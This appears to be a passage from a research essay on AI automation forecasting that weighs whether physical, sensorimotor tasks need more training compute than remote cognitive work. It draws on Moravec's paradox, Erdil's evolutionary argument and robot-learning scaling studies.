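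A surgeon who operates through a robotic instrument is in much the same position, moving controls at a console while the instrument moves inside the patient. Erdil's reason for putting surgeons among the dexterous occupations still applies, because someone has to guide the blade. The law may also require a licensed surgeon, but it would do so even if the AI were flawless.

A lorry driver operates an existing machine with only a few controls. Driving demands a great deal of perception but little dexterity, so a test based on manual skill would not count it as a physical task. The driver may also couple the trailer, strap down the load and deal with a jammed door at the depot. Software that drives perfectly would do none of these other tasks, so it would automate only part of the job.

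Warehouse picking shows why human standards of skill are unreliable here. Suppose software already tells the picker which shelf to go to and which item to take. The picker still has to walk there, find the item among others and pick it up without dropping or crushing it. Nearly all of this remaining work is sensorimotor, and k is supposed to capture how much compute it would take to learn. The fact that most people could do the work on their first day doesn't show that the compute requirement is modest.

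A final example is a technician who follows an AI system's instructions through an earpiece. The AI identifies the fault and chooses the repair, so a beginner may be able to do work that used to need an expert. By Davidson's broad definition, the technician still does cognitive work as well as physical labour, because their brain has to turn "loosen the left-hand nut" into movements of the arm and fingers. An AI system might be able to give every necessary instruction without being able to carry out any of them.

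### One repair, part by part

The same distinctions apply within a single job. The table divides the repair of a leaking joint under a kitchen sink into seven parts. The column on sensorimotor demand applies to each part the test that Erdil uses for whole occupations.

| Part of the repair | Davidson, broad reading | Davidson, narrow reading | Sensorimotor demand (Erdil's test) | Kind of task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
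| Ask about the leak and agree a price | Cognitive | Cognitive | Low | Remote |
| Diagnose the fault over video | Cognitive | Cognitive | Some perception, no movement | Remote |
| Choose a repair and order the part | Cognitive | Cognitive | Low | Remote |
| Carry in the tools and reach the joint | Cognitive, except for the muscles | Physical labour | High | Physical |
| Replace the fitting, partly by feel | Cognitive, except for the muscles | Physical labour | High | Physical |
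| Run the water and look for drips | Cognitive, except for turning the tap | Cognitive, except for turning the tap | Low | Physical, but mostly perception |
| Certify the work, where a licensed plumber must | Cognitive | Cognitive | Low | Remote, but reserved for a human |

*GATE* would place all seven parts on its single scale of complexity. It could assign a very high compute requirement to replacing the fitting, but nothing in the model would show that the requirement is high because the task is physical.

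The two readings of Davidson differ mostly over reaching the joint and replacing the fitting. If this physical work takes half of a one-hour visit for which the plumber earns $60, about $30 of the pay is cognitive under the narrow reading. Under the broad reading, nearly all $60 is, because the brain is at work throughout. Davidson's weighting by earnings can't divide the pay for a minute in which brain and hand work together. Breaking the job into smaller tasks doesn't help, since even a single turn of the wrench involves both.

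The table also shows why calling plumbing "hard to automate" is too coarse. AI could take over the diagnosis and the ordering while a person, like the technician with the earpiece, still did all the work under the sink. Automating those remote parts would not help us estimate k, which depends on the physical part that is hardest to learn.

### Holding the body fixed

The compute requirement for a physical task is well defined if the human and the AI use the same body. For example, both could control a robot that a skilled person can operate from another room, using its cameras, its other sensors and a set of controls. The requirement for a sensorimotor task is then the effective compute needed to train a system that does the task with this robot as well as the person does. Both receive the same information and command the same motors, so any difference in their performance is a difference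 in skill. The requirement excludes the price of the robot, the customer's preferences and the law. It also excludes the supply of training data, which can be a separate input in a model of automation.

The AI is compared with the robot's operator, rather than with a plumber on site, so that k doesn't reflect the limits of the robot's hardware. Suppose the robot's gripper has no sense of touch, and nobody can use it to tell whether a thread has caught. If the AI were compared with a plumber working by hand, it might fail after any amount of training, and k would appear infinite because of a missing sensor.

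Davidson's broad reading comes closest to this definition because it includes everything the brain contributes and excludes the body. To match the definition, it would need to specify a robot and drop the condition about profitable adoption. The narrow reading can't be used to compare physical tasks with remote ones because it excludes the control of movement from the tasks that have a training requirement.

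With the robot's body held fixed, the requirement is only the compute at which the software is ready, so plumbers could keep their jobs long after that point if no suitable robot exists. For some tasks, there may not yet be a robot that even a skilled operator could use to do the work. A forecaster then has to imagine one, perhaps with hands about as strong and sensitive as a person's, which makes the estimate of k more speculative.

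## Whether Moravec's paradox implies a higher compute requirement

Moravec's paradox is the usual reason for expecting physical tasks to need more training compute than remote ones. But almost all of the numbers in Hans Moravec's writing on computation from 1976 to 2000 are estimates of runtime compute, whereas the physical offset k is a difference in training compute. Erdil's 2024 version of the argument is about learning, so it bears more directly on k.

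### Moravec's estimates of computing power

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that AI research was making disappointing progress because its computers were far too weak. He estimated that the human visual system carries out 10,000 simple operations a second, such as detecting edges, each on a whole image of a million points. The PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to do one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. A second estimate, based on the number of neurons in the whole nervous system, also gave a factor of about a million. So at this stage Moravec had a single shortfall for all of intelligence, and vision was the part he could measure best.

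In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power. He thought existing computers might manage it with better programs. He also suggested a test. If vision lacked only computing power, a PDP-10 should be able to process one image fully in 160,000 seconds (less than two days), and a newer machine should need about nine hours. Researchers could easily have waited that long, but in McCarthy's view they didn't have a program that could do the task.

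In *Mind Children*, Moravec later contrasted thought with movement and explained the difference by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and the brain's sensory and motor regions have improved throughout that time. Abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and people find it hard because they aren't yet very good at it.

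In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) judged that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. The gap between reasoning and movement is therefore six OOMs. Moravec derived it by comparing the speed of computers with the speed of nerve tissue, so it does not measure how much computation it takes to learn either skill, although it resembles an estimate of k.

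His third group included common-sense knowledge as well as perception and movement. His example of a lack of it was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, a mistake no current chatbot would make. Much remote work depends on this kind of common sense, so even in 1991 Moravec's grouping did not separate remote tasks from physical ones.

Moravec had a good reason to concentrate on runtime compute. In his essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he allows that existing hardware might conceivably be enough for reasoning, but calls the same idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. A robot must also process that data fast enough to act on it, a constraint that theorem proving doesn't have. This makes a high runtime requirement for sensorimotor tasks plausible, but a system that needs a lot of compute to run in real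 time can still need fairly little to train.

### The flooded landscape

Davidson borrowed the image of a slowly flooding landscape from Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The labels in the lowlands include "arithmetic" and "rote memorization", and those in the foothills include "theorem proving" and "chess playing". The three peaks are "locomotion", "hand-eye coordination" and "social interaction". The first two are sensorimotor skills, but much social interaction happens by phone and email. A modeller who took the labels literally would have to place calming an angry customer at about the same height as carrying a sofa downstairs.

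The meaning of height in the picture has also changed. In Moravec's "landscape of human competence", the high ground is whatever people are good at because their ancestors' survival depended on it. *AI: The Great Flood* (Thompson, 2023) reproduces the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 version, with a caption that defines height as difficulty for computers. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson measures the height of the water in training compute. These steps are natural, but each makes an assumption. Moravec gave no evidence that the skills people are best at take the most computation to learn. Davidson uses the picture to explain the effective FLOP gap, but doesn't say where physical skills lie on it.

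Moravec's figures for the heights also vary. In the 1998 paper he estimated that matching the human retina takes about 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching all of it should take 100 million MIPS. The chess computer Deep Blue, which had just beaten the world champion, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. These figures put chess, a foothill, only 1.5 OOMs below the whole brain, although in 1991 Moravec had put perception and movement six OOMs above chess. The two comparisons aren't quite alike, since the 1991 one concerns average computers and the 1998 one concerns the best chess machine in the world. But the gap depends too much on the choice of chess computer to be a good starting point for k.

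Moravec did briefly consider training. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, which would process large training sets and copy the results into every robot sold. In a discussion of the paper published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he added that most intuitive skill is unconscious and needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as fast hardware. That suggests intuitive skills require a lot of training, but he didn't estimate how much or say whether movement requires more than, say, judging people.

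### Whether the pattern is real

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would rate how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI. Researchers find many tasks that are easy for both too trivial to discuss, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe. Serious researchers also tend to avoid many tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Most of the remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so anyone who looks only at those will find that the tasks people find hard tend to be easy for AI, and vice versa.

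This is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a general law. It is a weaker objection to a positive k, because k depends only on the hardest physical task and the hardest remote task that people are paid to do. A single paid physical task that needs far more compute than any remote task would make k positive, even though machines took over spinning and welding long ago and thousands of other physical tasks were never difficult.

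Narayanan's second piece of evidence is harder to reconcile with a positive k. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until 2012, when deep learning suddenly made programs much better at recognising objects. Most of the underlying ideas dated from the 1980s, but researchers had lacked graphics chips fast enough to run them. So Moravec seems to have been right in 1976 that vision needed more computing power. But the training runs behind that breakthrough used much less compute than GPT-1's in 2018, and GPT-1 could not hold a conversation. Machines therefore needed far less training compute to recognise objects, which animals have been doing for a very long time, than to learn fluent English.

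If the oldest skills needed the most training compute, this should have happened in the opposite order. One possible explanation is that naming the objects in a photograph is only a small part of vision. Another is that researchers had collected millions of labelled photographs for machines to learn from. If these explanations are right, the compute a skill requires depends on which part of it a machine has to do and on the data available, as well as on the skill's age.

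### Erdil's evolutionary argument

Erdil finds Moravec's explanation of the paradox inadequate and rebuilds it from an estimate of what the brain computes and stores. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so recording one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, although two bits per pair would make it 750. Either way, the genome is about five orders of magnitude too small to list the brain's connections. Evolution could therefore only have shaped the brain's general layout, its methods of learning and some basic instincts, and can't have trained the brain the way developers train a neural network.

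Moravec noticed the same mismatch in 1998, though it is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that the brain has a billion years of experience encoded in it. He also noticed that the mismatch doesn't apply to small nervous systems. An insect has about a hundred thousand neurons, and its genome is large enough to specify how they all connect. The human genome could likewise specify a small circuit for walking or gripping, even though it couldn't specify the whole brain. A newborn foal stands within hours, which leaves little time for learning. If some human control of movement is also inborn, evolution has done part of the training, and an AI system would need extra training to make up for it. That would be a reason for a positive k, but Erdil treats instincts as a minor exception.

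If the genome can't store what the brain knows, the brain must learn most of it within one lifetime. Erdil assumes that each synapse does roughly one multiplication and one addition whenever it fires, and that it fires between 1 and 100 times a second. On these assumptions, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so the brain's training up to age 30 takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. (Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS gives 10²³ over the same period.) This total covers everything a person learns in that time, including walking and tax law, so it doesn't show how much compute either one requires.

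Next, Erdil compares the brain with AI, assuming that any difference in performance comes from compute, data or algorithms. The largest AI systems already have more compute and data than the brain. GPT-6 Astra's training used 100 to 10,000 times as much computation as Erdil's estimate for the brain, and language models train on far more text than anybody could read. If their algorithms were as good as the brain's, they should be better than people at everything. They are not, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some skills. Its algorithms are clearly not better for every skill, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them.

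The weak point of this step is data. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil 2025) lists four things that together should be enough to build a network that can do any cognitive task a brain can do: about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run it, about 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, as much data as a person encounters while growing up, and a good enough learning algorithm. Erdil thinks that for most tasks AI developers lack only the algorithm. But for physical tasks, they may well lack the data too. A plumber has decades of continuous sensory experience from their own hands, and no dataset on the scale of the internet records how a pipe thread feels when it catches. If a robot fails to fit a pipe, the cause could therefore be missing data, and we couldn't infer that the brain has a better algorithm for the task.

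Finally, Erdil expects the brain's algorithms to have the greatest advantage in skills that are old and have made a large difference to survival and reproduction for most of their history. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Simple communication is old too, but being good at it is of little use to an animal if the rest of its species is bad at it, so natural selection did little to improve it until recently. The reasoning that distinguishes people from chimpanzees is too new.

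Erdil suggests comparing the best people with the average person after equal training as a rough check on how much selection a skill has undergone, because strong selection leaves little variation. Some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others, but people don't differ that much in how efficiently they digest food. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers stand out, so they regard chess as harder than muscle control. Erdil admits that this measure doesn't always work well. It would also be difficult to apply to plumbers, whose training and natural dexterity are hard to separate.

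Older skills are not necessarily better optimised. If natural selection had found a nearly perfect way of controlling limbs 300 million years ago, later evolution would have added almost nothing. Erdil acknowledges this, and replies that AI's poor performance on some tasks is a reason to believe there was a lot of room for improvement. But the argument is also meant to explain that poor performance, so the performance can't provide much independent support for it.

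Narayanan doubts that reasoning is a separate skill. Reasoning may be new, but it builds on abilities that animal brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and perhaps nothing can reason well without them. The early reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked in closed worlds of toy blocks and failed outside them. If Narayanan is right, a machine that can do the hardest remote work must already have reproduced much of what evolution developed for sensing and movement, so k should be small.

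Erdil's view has held up better on this point. In 2024 he predicted that AI would automate mathematics, scientific reasoning and software engineering relatively early. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), a declaration by Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists, accepts that AI can now solve major mathematical problems. The systems that solve them have never had to walk or pick anything up, but they learned from an enormous amount of text by people who had. Narayanan could therefore reply that they acquired the foundation from that text.

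Evolution improved the body as well as the brain. Erdil's description of an optimised skill includes supporting hardware such as eyes and ears, and skin and tendons also fit it. Because k compares an AI system with a person operating the same robot, these physical advantages don't count towards k. Part of what makes people good at handling objects is therefore irrelevant to the training requirement, though nobody knows how large that part is.

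Erdil calls the whole picture speculative and says it rests on "less evidence than we might prefer". He offers it as a way to rank tasks, for use alongside other evidence, and doesn't give a number of OOMs for any task.

### From an order to a number of OOMs

To get from the ranking to a value of k, we need to know how training compute depends on the quality of the learning algorithm. Cotra's method provides a convenient way to set this out. It treats the training requirement as a product:

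training requirement = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

The first factor reflects the size of the network, the second is the horizon length, and the third is the number of examples. Because the factors multiply, k is the sum of three differences in OOMs, one for each factor. A better learning algorithm mainly reduces the number of examples, so Erdil's argument suggests that the third difference is positive.

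Suppose a person needs the same number of examples to learn to negotiate a contract as to learn to fit a pipe, and AI needs 100 times as many as a person for the contract and 10,000 times as many for the pipe. If the other two factors are the same for both tasks, k is 2. If AI needs only 300 times as many examples as a person for the pipe, k is about 0.5. Erdil's ranking fits both values equally well, and would also fit a k of 6.

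The calculation also assumes that more computation can make up for a worse algorithm. In his 2025 essay, Erdil expects the first human-level AI systems to do this, using more compute for training and running than the brain does. But he doesn't say how much extra compute would make up for a given difference in algorithm quality, or whether the amount is the same for movement as for reasoning. Moravec and McCarthy disagreed about much the same question in 1976, though they were discussing the computing power needed to run a program. If McCarthy's doubt applies to the way today's robots learn, a larger training run may not help, and no finite k would describe the problem.

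That essay also considers how long it might take to find an algorithm as good as the brain's. Developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total so far, and Erdil takes 10⁴⁵ FLOP as an upper limit on the useful computation that evolution could have done. He spreads the probability of success evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. A thousandfold increase in cumulative compute by 2030 would cover three of those 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of about 20%. He halves this to allow for the model being wrong.

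This estimate measures the computation used to discover an algorithm, which the training requirement doesn't include. Suppose the only thing still needed to automate plumbing is a better way of learning from touch. Researchers might not discover it until 2045, and training might then take only 10²⁷ FLOP. A modeller who raised k to reproduce that delay would get the date right only by luck, because the discovery wouldn't depend on the size of the largest training run.

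Erdil's argument therefore gives weak support to the claim that physical tasks will be automated after remote ones, but it doesn't establish the size of any difference in compute. He expects a task to be automated earlier if AI can train on much more data than a person sees, so physical tasks could come last simply because robots have little data. The argument implies that physical tasks need more training compute only if remote and physical tasks have comparable data, or if developers can use extra compute to make up for missing data.

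### The case for a lower requirement

The horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has helped, points in the opposite direction. With the network and the number of examples held fixed, a task with a horizon ten times as long takes ten times as much compute to learn. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the difference between a horizon of ten seconds and one of a month at about five OOMs. (A month is 2.6 million seconds, so the exact figure is 5.4.)

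A robot's attempt to pick up a box succeeds or fails within seconds, but a person managing a project through a computer may not know for months whether an early decision was a mistake. If the hardest sensorimotor tasks resemble picking up the box and the hardest remote tasks resemble managing the project, this difference in horizon alone contributes about −5 to k. This is the only argument considered so far that includes an estimate of its effect on k.

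However, a lot of physical work has much slower feedback than picking up a box. The table gives rough horizons for several kinds of work, based on when someone would normally notice a mistake.

| Work | When a mistake shows | OOMs above a ten-second horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking up a box | Within ten seconds | 0 |
| Sealing a pipe joint that may drip slowly | After a week | 4.8 |
| Pouring concrete | At a strength test after 28 days | 5.4 |
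| Managing a month-long project (remote) | After a month | 5.4 |
| Pruning a fruit tree | At the next year's harvest | 6.5 |
| Fitting an artificial hip | After up to ten years | 7.5 |

Some of these delays come from the part of the job that could be done remotely. It takes a season to evaluate the choice of which branch to cut, but someone could make that choice from a video, and it's immediately clear whether the cut landed in the right place. In other work, the sensorimotor part also has a long horizon. How firmly a surgeon seats an artificial hip may affect how long it lasts, though nothing may look wrong at the time, and an overtightened fitting can hold for days before it cracks.

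A reliability requirement lengthens the horizon even when each attempt is short. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, reports that industrial customers routinely rejected mobile robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. The customers expected at least six months between missteps. To find out whether a software change has made such failures rarer, a developer has to watch the robot, or a fleet of them, for a very long time.

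The same applies to grasping. A robot that takes ten seconds to pick up an item and drops one in 10,000 makes a mistake about every 28 hours. It takes several days of operation to tell whether a change has halved that rate, so the effective horizon is about 10⁵ seconds or more, which removes at least four of the 5.4 OOMs. Slips that don't end in a drop give some earlier warning, so the reduction is probably smaller. But an employer would be unlikely to accept a robot that dropped one pane of glass in every ten, so the ten-second horizon is realistic only for the early stages of learning.

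The long horizon of remote work is also doubtful. Davidson calls the usefulness of the horizon concept debatable, and he guessed that developers would train AI to do every cognitive task using training horizons shorter than a year. Language models fit his guess so far. They learn mostly by predicting the next word, where feedback is immediate, and they can now complete a fair share of freelance projects that take people hours or days. If training on short examples is mostly enough for long remote tasks, remote work doesn't need the extra five OOMs, and most of the reason for a negative k disappears.

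Physical tasks might also need a smaller network. Moravec wrote in 2000 that useful robots "don't need full human-scale brainpower". He thought 5,000 MIPS, roughly the power of a lizard's brain, would be enough for almost any simple chore, compared with 100 million MIPS for a human brain. The lizard's brain is therefore 4.3 OOMs smaller. If training compute grows with the square of network size, as Davidson assumes, the training requirement is 8.6 OOMs lower.

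This estimate is implausibly optimistic. Moravec expected these robots by about 2010, but they did not appear, even though personal computers passed 5,000 MIPS well before then. He had also said that they would follow fixed programs and be unable to adapt. He thought a robot that could learn quickly by rehearsing tasks in simulation would need 5 million MIPS, about a twentieth of a human brain. By the same rule, such a robot would need 2.6 OOMs less training compute than a full-sized brain. Even that assumes that the hardest remote task needs the compute of a whole brain and the hardest physical task needs less, which seems wrong for surgery.

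Child development offers some support for a lower compute requirement for physical tasks. Most children can grasp objects and walk after little more than a year, by which time the brain has done about a thirtieth of the computation it will do by the age of 30, or 1.5 OOMs less. But children may learn to walk quickly because evolution gave them an excellent method for learning it. Machines don't have that method, so they could need much more compute than a child does.

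The evolutionary argument and the horizon argument are compatible because they concern different factors of the same product. If the networks are the same size and the difference in horizon counts in full, k is positive only if AI needs more than 250,000 times as many examples for the hardest physical task as for the hardest remote one. If the horizon doesn't matter, needing twice as many examples is enough to make k positive, though it would be only 0.3. Evolutionary history doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth, but experiments can measure how many examples a robot needs.

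## What robot-learning experiments show about compute and data

Developers train robot models with far less compute than language models. If that were because physical tasks need little compute, k would probably be negative. But developers may use little compute because they lack the data to use more, in which case we can infer almost nothing about k from the size of today's robot models.

### The compute behind robot models

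Recent robot models are mostly neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", and output movements. Developers first train them on a broad collection of data (pretraining) and then on examples of particular tasks (fine-tuning). Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models that had controlled a real robot to handle objects. The table compares four of these models, all from 2025, with Grok 4.

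| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | OOMs below Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | 6.1 × 10²² | 3.9 |
| Helix | Figure | 8.8 × 10²² | 3.8 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | NVIDIA | 5.8 × 10²³ | 2.9 |
| Cosmos video model, fine-tuned for robot control | NVIDIA and Meta | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0 |

These figures include the training of any language or vision model whose parameters affect the robot's actions. Training on robot data alone takes much less compute. The largest example Epoch AI identified, for GR00T-N1.5, used about 10²³ FLOP, which is 3.7 orders of magnitude less than Grok 4. Some of its data came from simulations.

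Epoch AI describes the overall gap as a factor of about 100, because it compares trend lines instead of individual models. Two Google systems from 2022 raise the trend for robots. Both contained the large language model PaLM, and at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP they are still the largest robot entries in the dataset. But the dataset leaves out some important models whose compute is too uncertain, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics. It also excludes compute used to generate training data. The largest of NVIDIA's Cosmos models took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly 20 times as much as GR00T-N1, a robot model trained partly on Cosmos output.

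The dataset ends in mid-2025, and robot models have grown since then. GEN-1, which the robotics company Generalist released in April 2026, was trained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings from devices worn by people doing manual activities. Its training compute can only be guessed. If it has 7 billion parameters, like the company's previous model, and processes 1,000 tokens (small units of data) per second of experience, then one pass through the data takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP, at about six FLOP per parameter per token. Even with ten times as many tokens per second, the total would be three orders of magnitude below GPT-6 Astra's.

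### Scaling studies before 2025

Researchers study what limits a model's performance by training many versions, varying one input at a time and fitting a curve to the results. The curve is usually a power law, in which the error is proportional to the amount of that input raised to a negative exponent. With an exponent of −0.3, ten times as much data halves the error.

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, screened 327 papers for results of this kind and fitted a separate curve to each one. They measured error as the percentage of attempts that failed.

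| Ingredient | Number of fits | Mean exponent | Increase that halves the error, at the median exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | 131 | −0.276 | 24× |
| Model size | 34 | −0.246 | 56× |
| Compute | 24 | −0.141 | 736× |

The bottom row matters most for k and has the weakest support. All 24 compute fits come from a single paper, whose runs used between 4 × 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. The largest was eight OOMs smaller than GPT-6 Astra's training run. The mean exponent was −0.304 for tasks set in a kitchen and −0.050 for tasks set in a study room, where the confidence interval includes zero. Sartor and Thompson conclude that compute helps more in pretraining than in fine-tuning. But their four pretraining fits have the same mean, median and interval as the four kitchen fits, so they are apparently the same fits, and pretraining may only look better because the kitchen tasks were easier.

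They also report that robot performance improves faster with scale than language performance does. The robot exponents describe failed attempts at tasks, while the language exponents describe how well a model predicts text, so this comparison doesn't show that k is low. The averages also leave out the 13% of fits with exponents outside the range from −1 to 0, including any in which more resources didn't help.

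The data exponent was −0.389 for familiar tasks and −0.155 for unfamiliar ones, so ten times as much data cut failures by about 60% on tasks like those in training but by only about 30% on new ones. Physical work often varies from job to job, as plumbing does, so the 30% figure probably describes most of it better.

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) investigated what kind of data helps. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and tested the resulting models more than 15,000 times on real robots. For two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, they varied the number of objects, places and demonstrations. Performance followed a power law in the number of objects and places, with exponents that Sartor and Thompson put between −0.446 and −0.844. Adding demonstrations in the same places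 stopped helping after about 800 of the 6,400 available. Training in 32 places, each with a different object, was enough for a success rate of around 90% in new places with new objects.

The experiment also varied the size of the network's two parts. Enlarging the part that processes images raised the score for pouring water from 0.66 to 0.90 out of 1. Enlarging the part that generates movements did not improve the score, and the largest version did slightly worse than the smallest. For this simple task, extra compute helped only in image processing, though the data came from just 32 places and might have been too limited for a larger movement network to show any benefit.

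### Driving

The most careful scaling study of a physical task is about driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of human driving recorded by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. They trained 84 models, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, at seven compute budgets that started at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and spanned a little over two orders of magnitude. Each model was given five seconds of traffic and predicted how the road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

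Prediction error fell as a power law in compute, and so did the number of failures when the models drove in a simulator. A failure meant a collision or progress that differed a lot from the human driver's. The simulator result matters more for driving, because a model with slightly lower prediction error doesn't always drive better.

At any given compute budget, the best driving model had about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model and trained on correspondingly more data. This finding concerns how to divide compute between model size and data, so it doesn't show that driving needs less compute. The results also show how quickly data can run out. The best number of parameters grew with compute to the power 0.63 and the best number of examples with compute to the power 0.44, so each tenfold increase in compute calls for about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times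 as many examples. If that trend held for another seven orders of magnitude, which would bring the training runs to about the same compute as GPT-6 Astra's, the models would need 1,200 times as many examples.

The results already show signs of a limit, because they fit a power law better with an added constant, which represents error that more compute can't remove. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the constant comes from the limited dataset, overlap between its examples and the simplified input. The models received the positions and speeds of road users instead of camera images, so the study leaves out most of perception.

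The study also qualifies the argument that physical tasks can't benefit from the extra runtime compute in *GATE*. In the simulator, the model generated 128 possible routes every tenth of a second and chose one. In separate prediction tests, generating more candidates improved accuracy up to a point, after which a larger model was a better use of compute. Although a robot can't undo dropping a pane of glass, it can use extra compute to compare several grips before lifting it, provided it does so quickly.

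### Newer studies of handling objects

Since 2025, several companies have assembled datasets large enough to study pretraining for manipulation (handling objects). Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes models trained in 2025 on 270,000 hours of manipulation data. The company varied model size, pretraining compute and the amount of data, and measured how accurately the models predicted the next movement. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. With a large enough model, error on new tasks fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data.

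Generalist links this to Moravec's paradox. In language, researchers had seen this failure to absorb more data only in models of around 10 million parameters, a hundred times fewer. The company suggests that physical intelligence may therefore have a higher compute threshold. If training compute grows with the square of model size, as Davidson assumes, a hundredfold difference in size means a difference of four OOMs in training compute.

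This is the most direct experimental argument for a positive k, but it's weak. The size at which a model stops absorbing data depends on the amount and variety of the data, so thresholds from different datasets aren't comparable. A threshold for benefiting from pretraining is also very different from the requirement for the hardest task, and 7 billion parameters is small for a language model. The driving results are evidence against a positive k, since the best driving models were unusually small.

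Other developers find that more data helps but disagree about how scarce it is. Generalist said in its GEN-0 announcement that data no longer limited robotics and that it was collecting 10,000 new hours a week. Xiaomi (2026) calls data scarcity the main limit on how far robot models have scaled. Its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 trained on 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, plus data from real robots, and its error in predicting movements fell steadily as data and model size grew. Physical Intelligence tested the effect of varied data by removing parts of π0.5's training data. Without recordings from many other homes, the rate at which the robot followed instructions fell from 86% to 66% in tests similar to its training. Removing images and text from the web did not change that rate.

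Figure ran the clearest comparison with real robots, for its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026. One version started from random parameters and learned only from examples of the tasks. The other first trained on Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour. According to the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技, in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the task examples, network design and training settings were otherwise the same. Pretraining raised the success rate in unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%. But because it added both data and compute, the experiment doesn't show which of the two had limited the robot's performance.

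### Success rates in unfamiliar places

The 56% comes from 237 successes in 420 attempts in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, as 爱范儿 reported in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). The robot had to tidy 13 to 15 toys, make a bed, or fold towels and put them in a basket. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without a person intervening for safety. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but it had practised the three tasks elsewhere.

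Other results vary a different part of the situation, so the rates in the table aren't directly comparable.

| System | What was new to the robot | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helix 2.5 | The home and the objects | 56% |
| π0.7 | Folding shirts with this particular robot | 80% |
| GEN-1 | The task and the robot, before about an hour of practice data | 99% |
| Warehouse picking robots | Little, since the site suits the robot | Over 99% |

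The π0.7 result comes closest to the comparison that defines k, in which an AI system and a person control the same robot. The model folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on an industrial robot, although Physical Intelligence had no recordings of that robot folding laundry. The Decoder reports the company's claim that experienced operators did about as well on their first attempt with the same robot. A first attempt is an easy standard, because operators improve with practice and an employer wouldn't judge a plumber that way.

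GEN-1's 99% is an average over three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. On the same tasks, GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a model without pretraining averaged 19%. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task the company has tried, and that some jobs need even higher reliability.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an outside assessment for Epoch AI, draws on demonstrations, commercial deployments and interviews with roboticists. It found that warehouse robots picked varied items with over 99% reliability, and perhaps 99.9%, whereas Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on a set of difficult challenges, such as using a key. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a PC case, and furniture assembly had barely begun. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Few developers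 had tested whether a skill worked with new objects or in new places. Rivière and Denain ran no robot trials themselves, and the rates in the first three rows of the table come from the developers.

### Why the fitted curves can't be extended to human reliability

A naive way to estimate the compute needed to match a person is to apply a fitted exponent to a current success rate. Suppose a model trained with 10²³ FLOP fails 44% of the time, as Helix 2.5 does, and a human worker fails 1% of the time. The next table uses three of the exponents from Sartor and Thompson's compute fits.

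| Exponent | Extra OOMs for 99% success | Compute for 99% success (FLOP) | Extra OOMs for 99.9% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.304 (kitchen tasks) | 5.4 | 10^28.4 | 8.7 |
| −0.141 (mean) | 11.7 | 10^34.7 | 18.7 |
| −0.050 (tasks in a study) | 32.9 | 10^55.9 | 52.9 |

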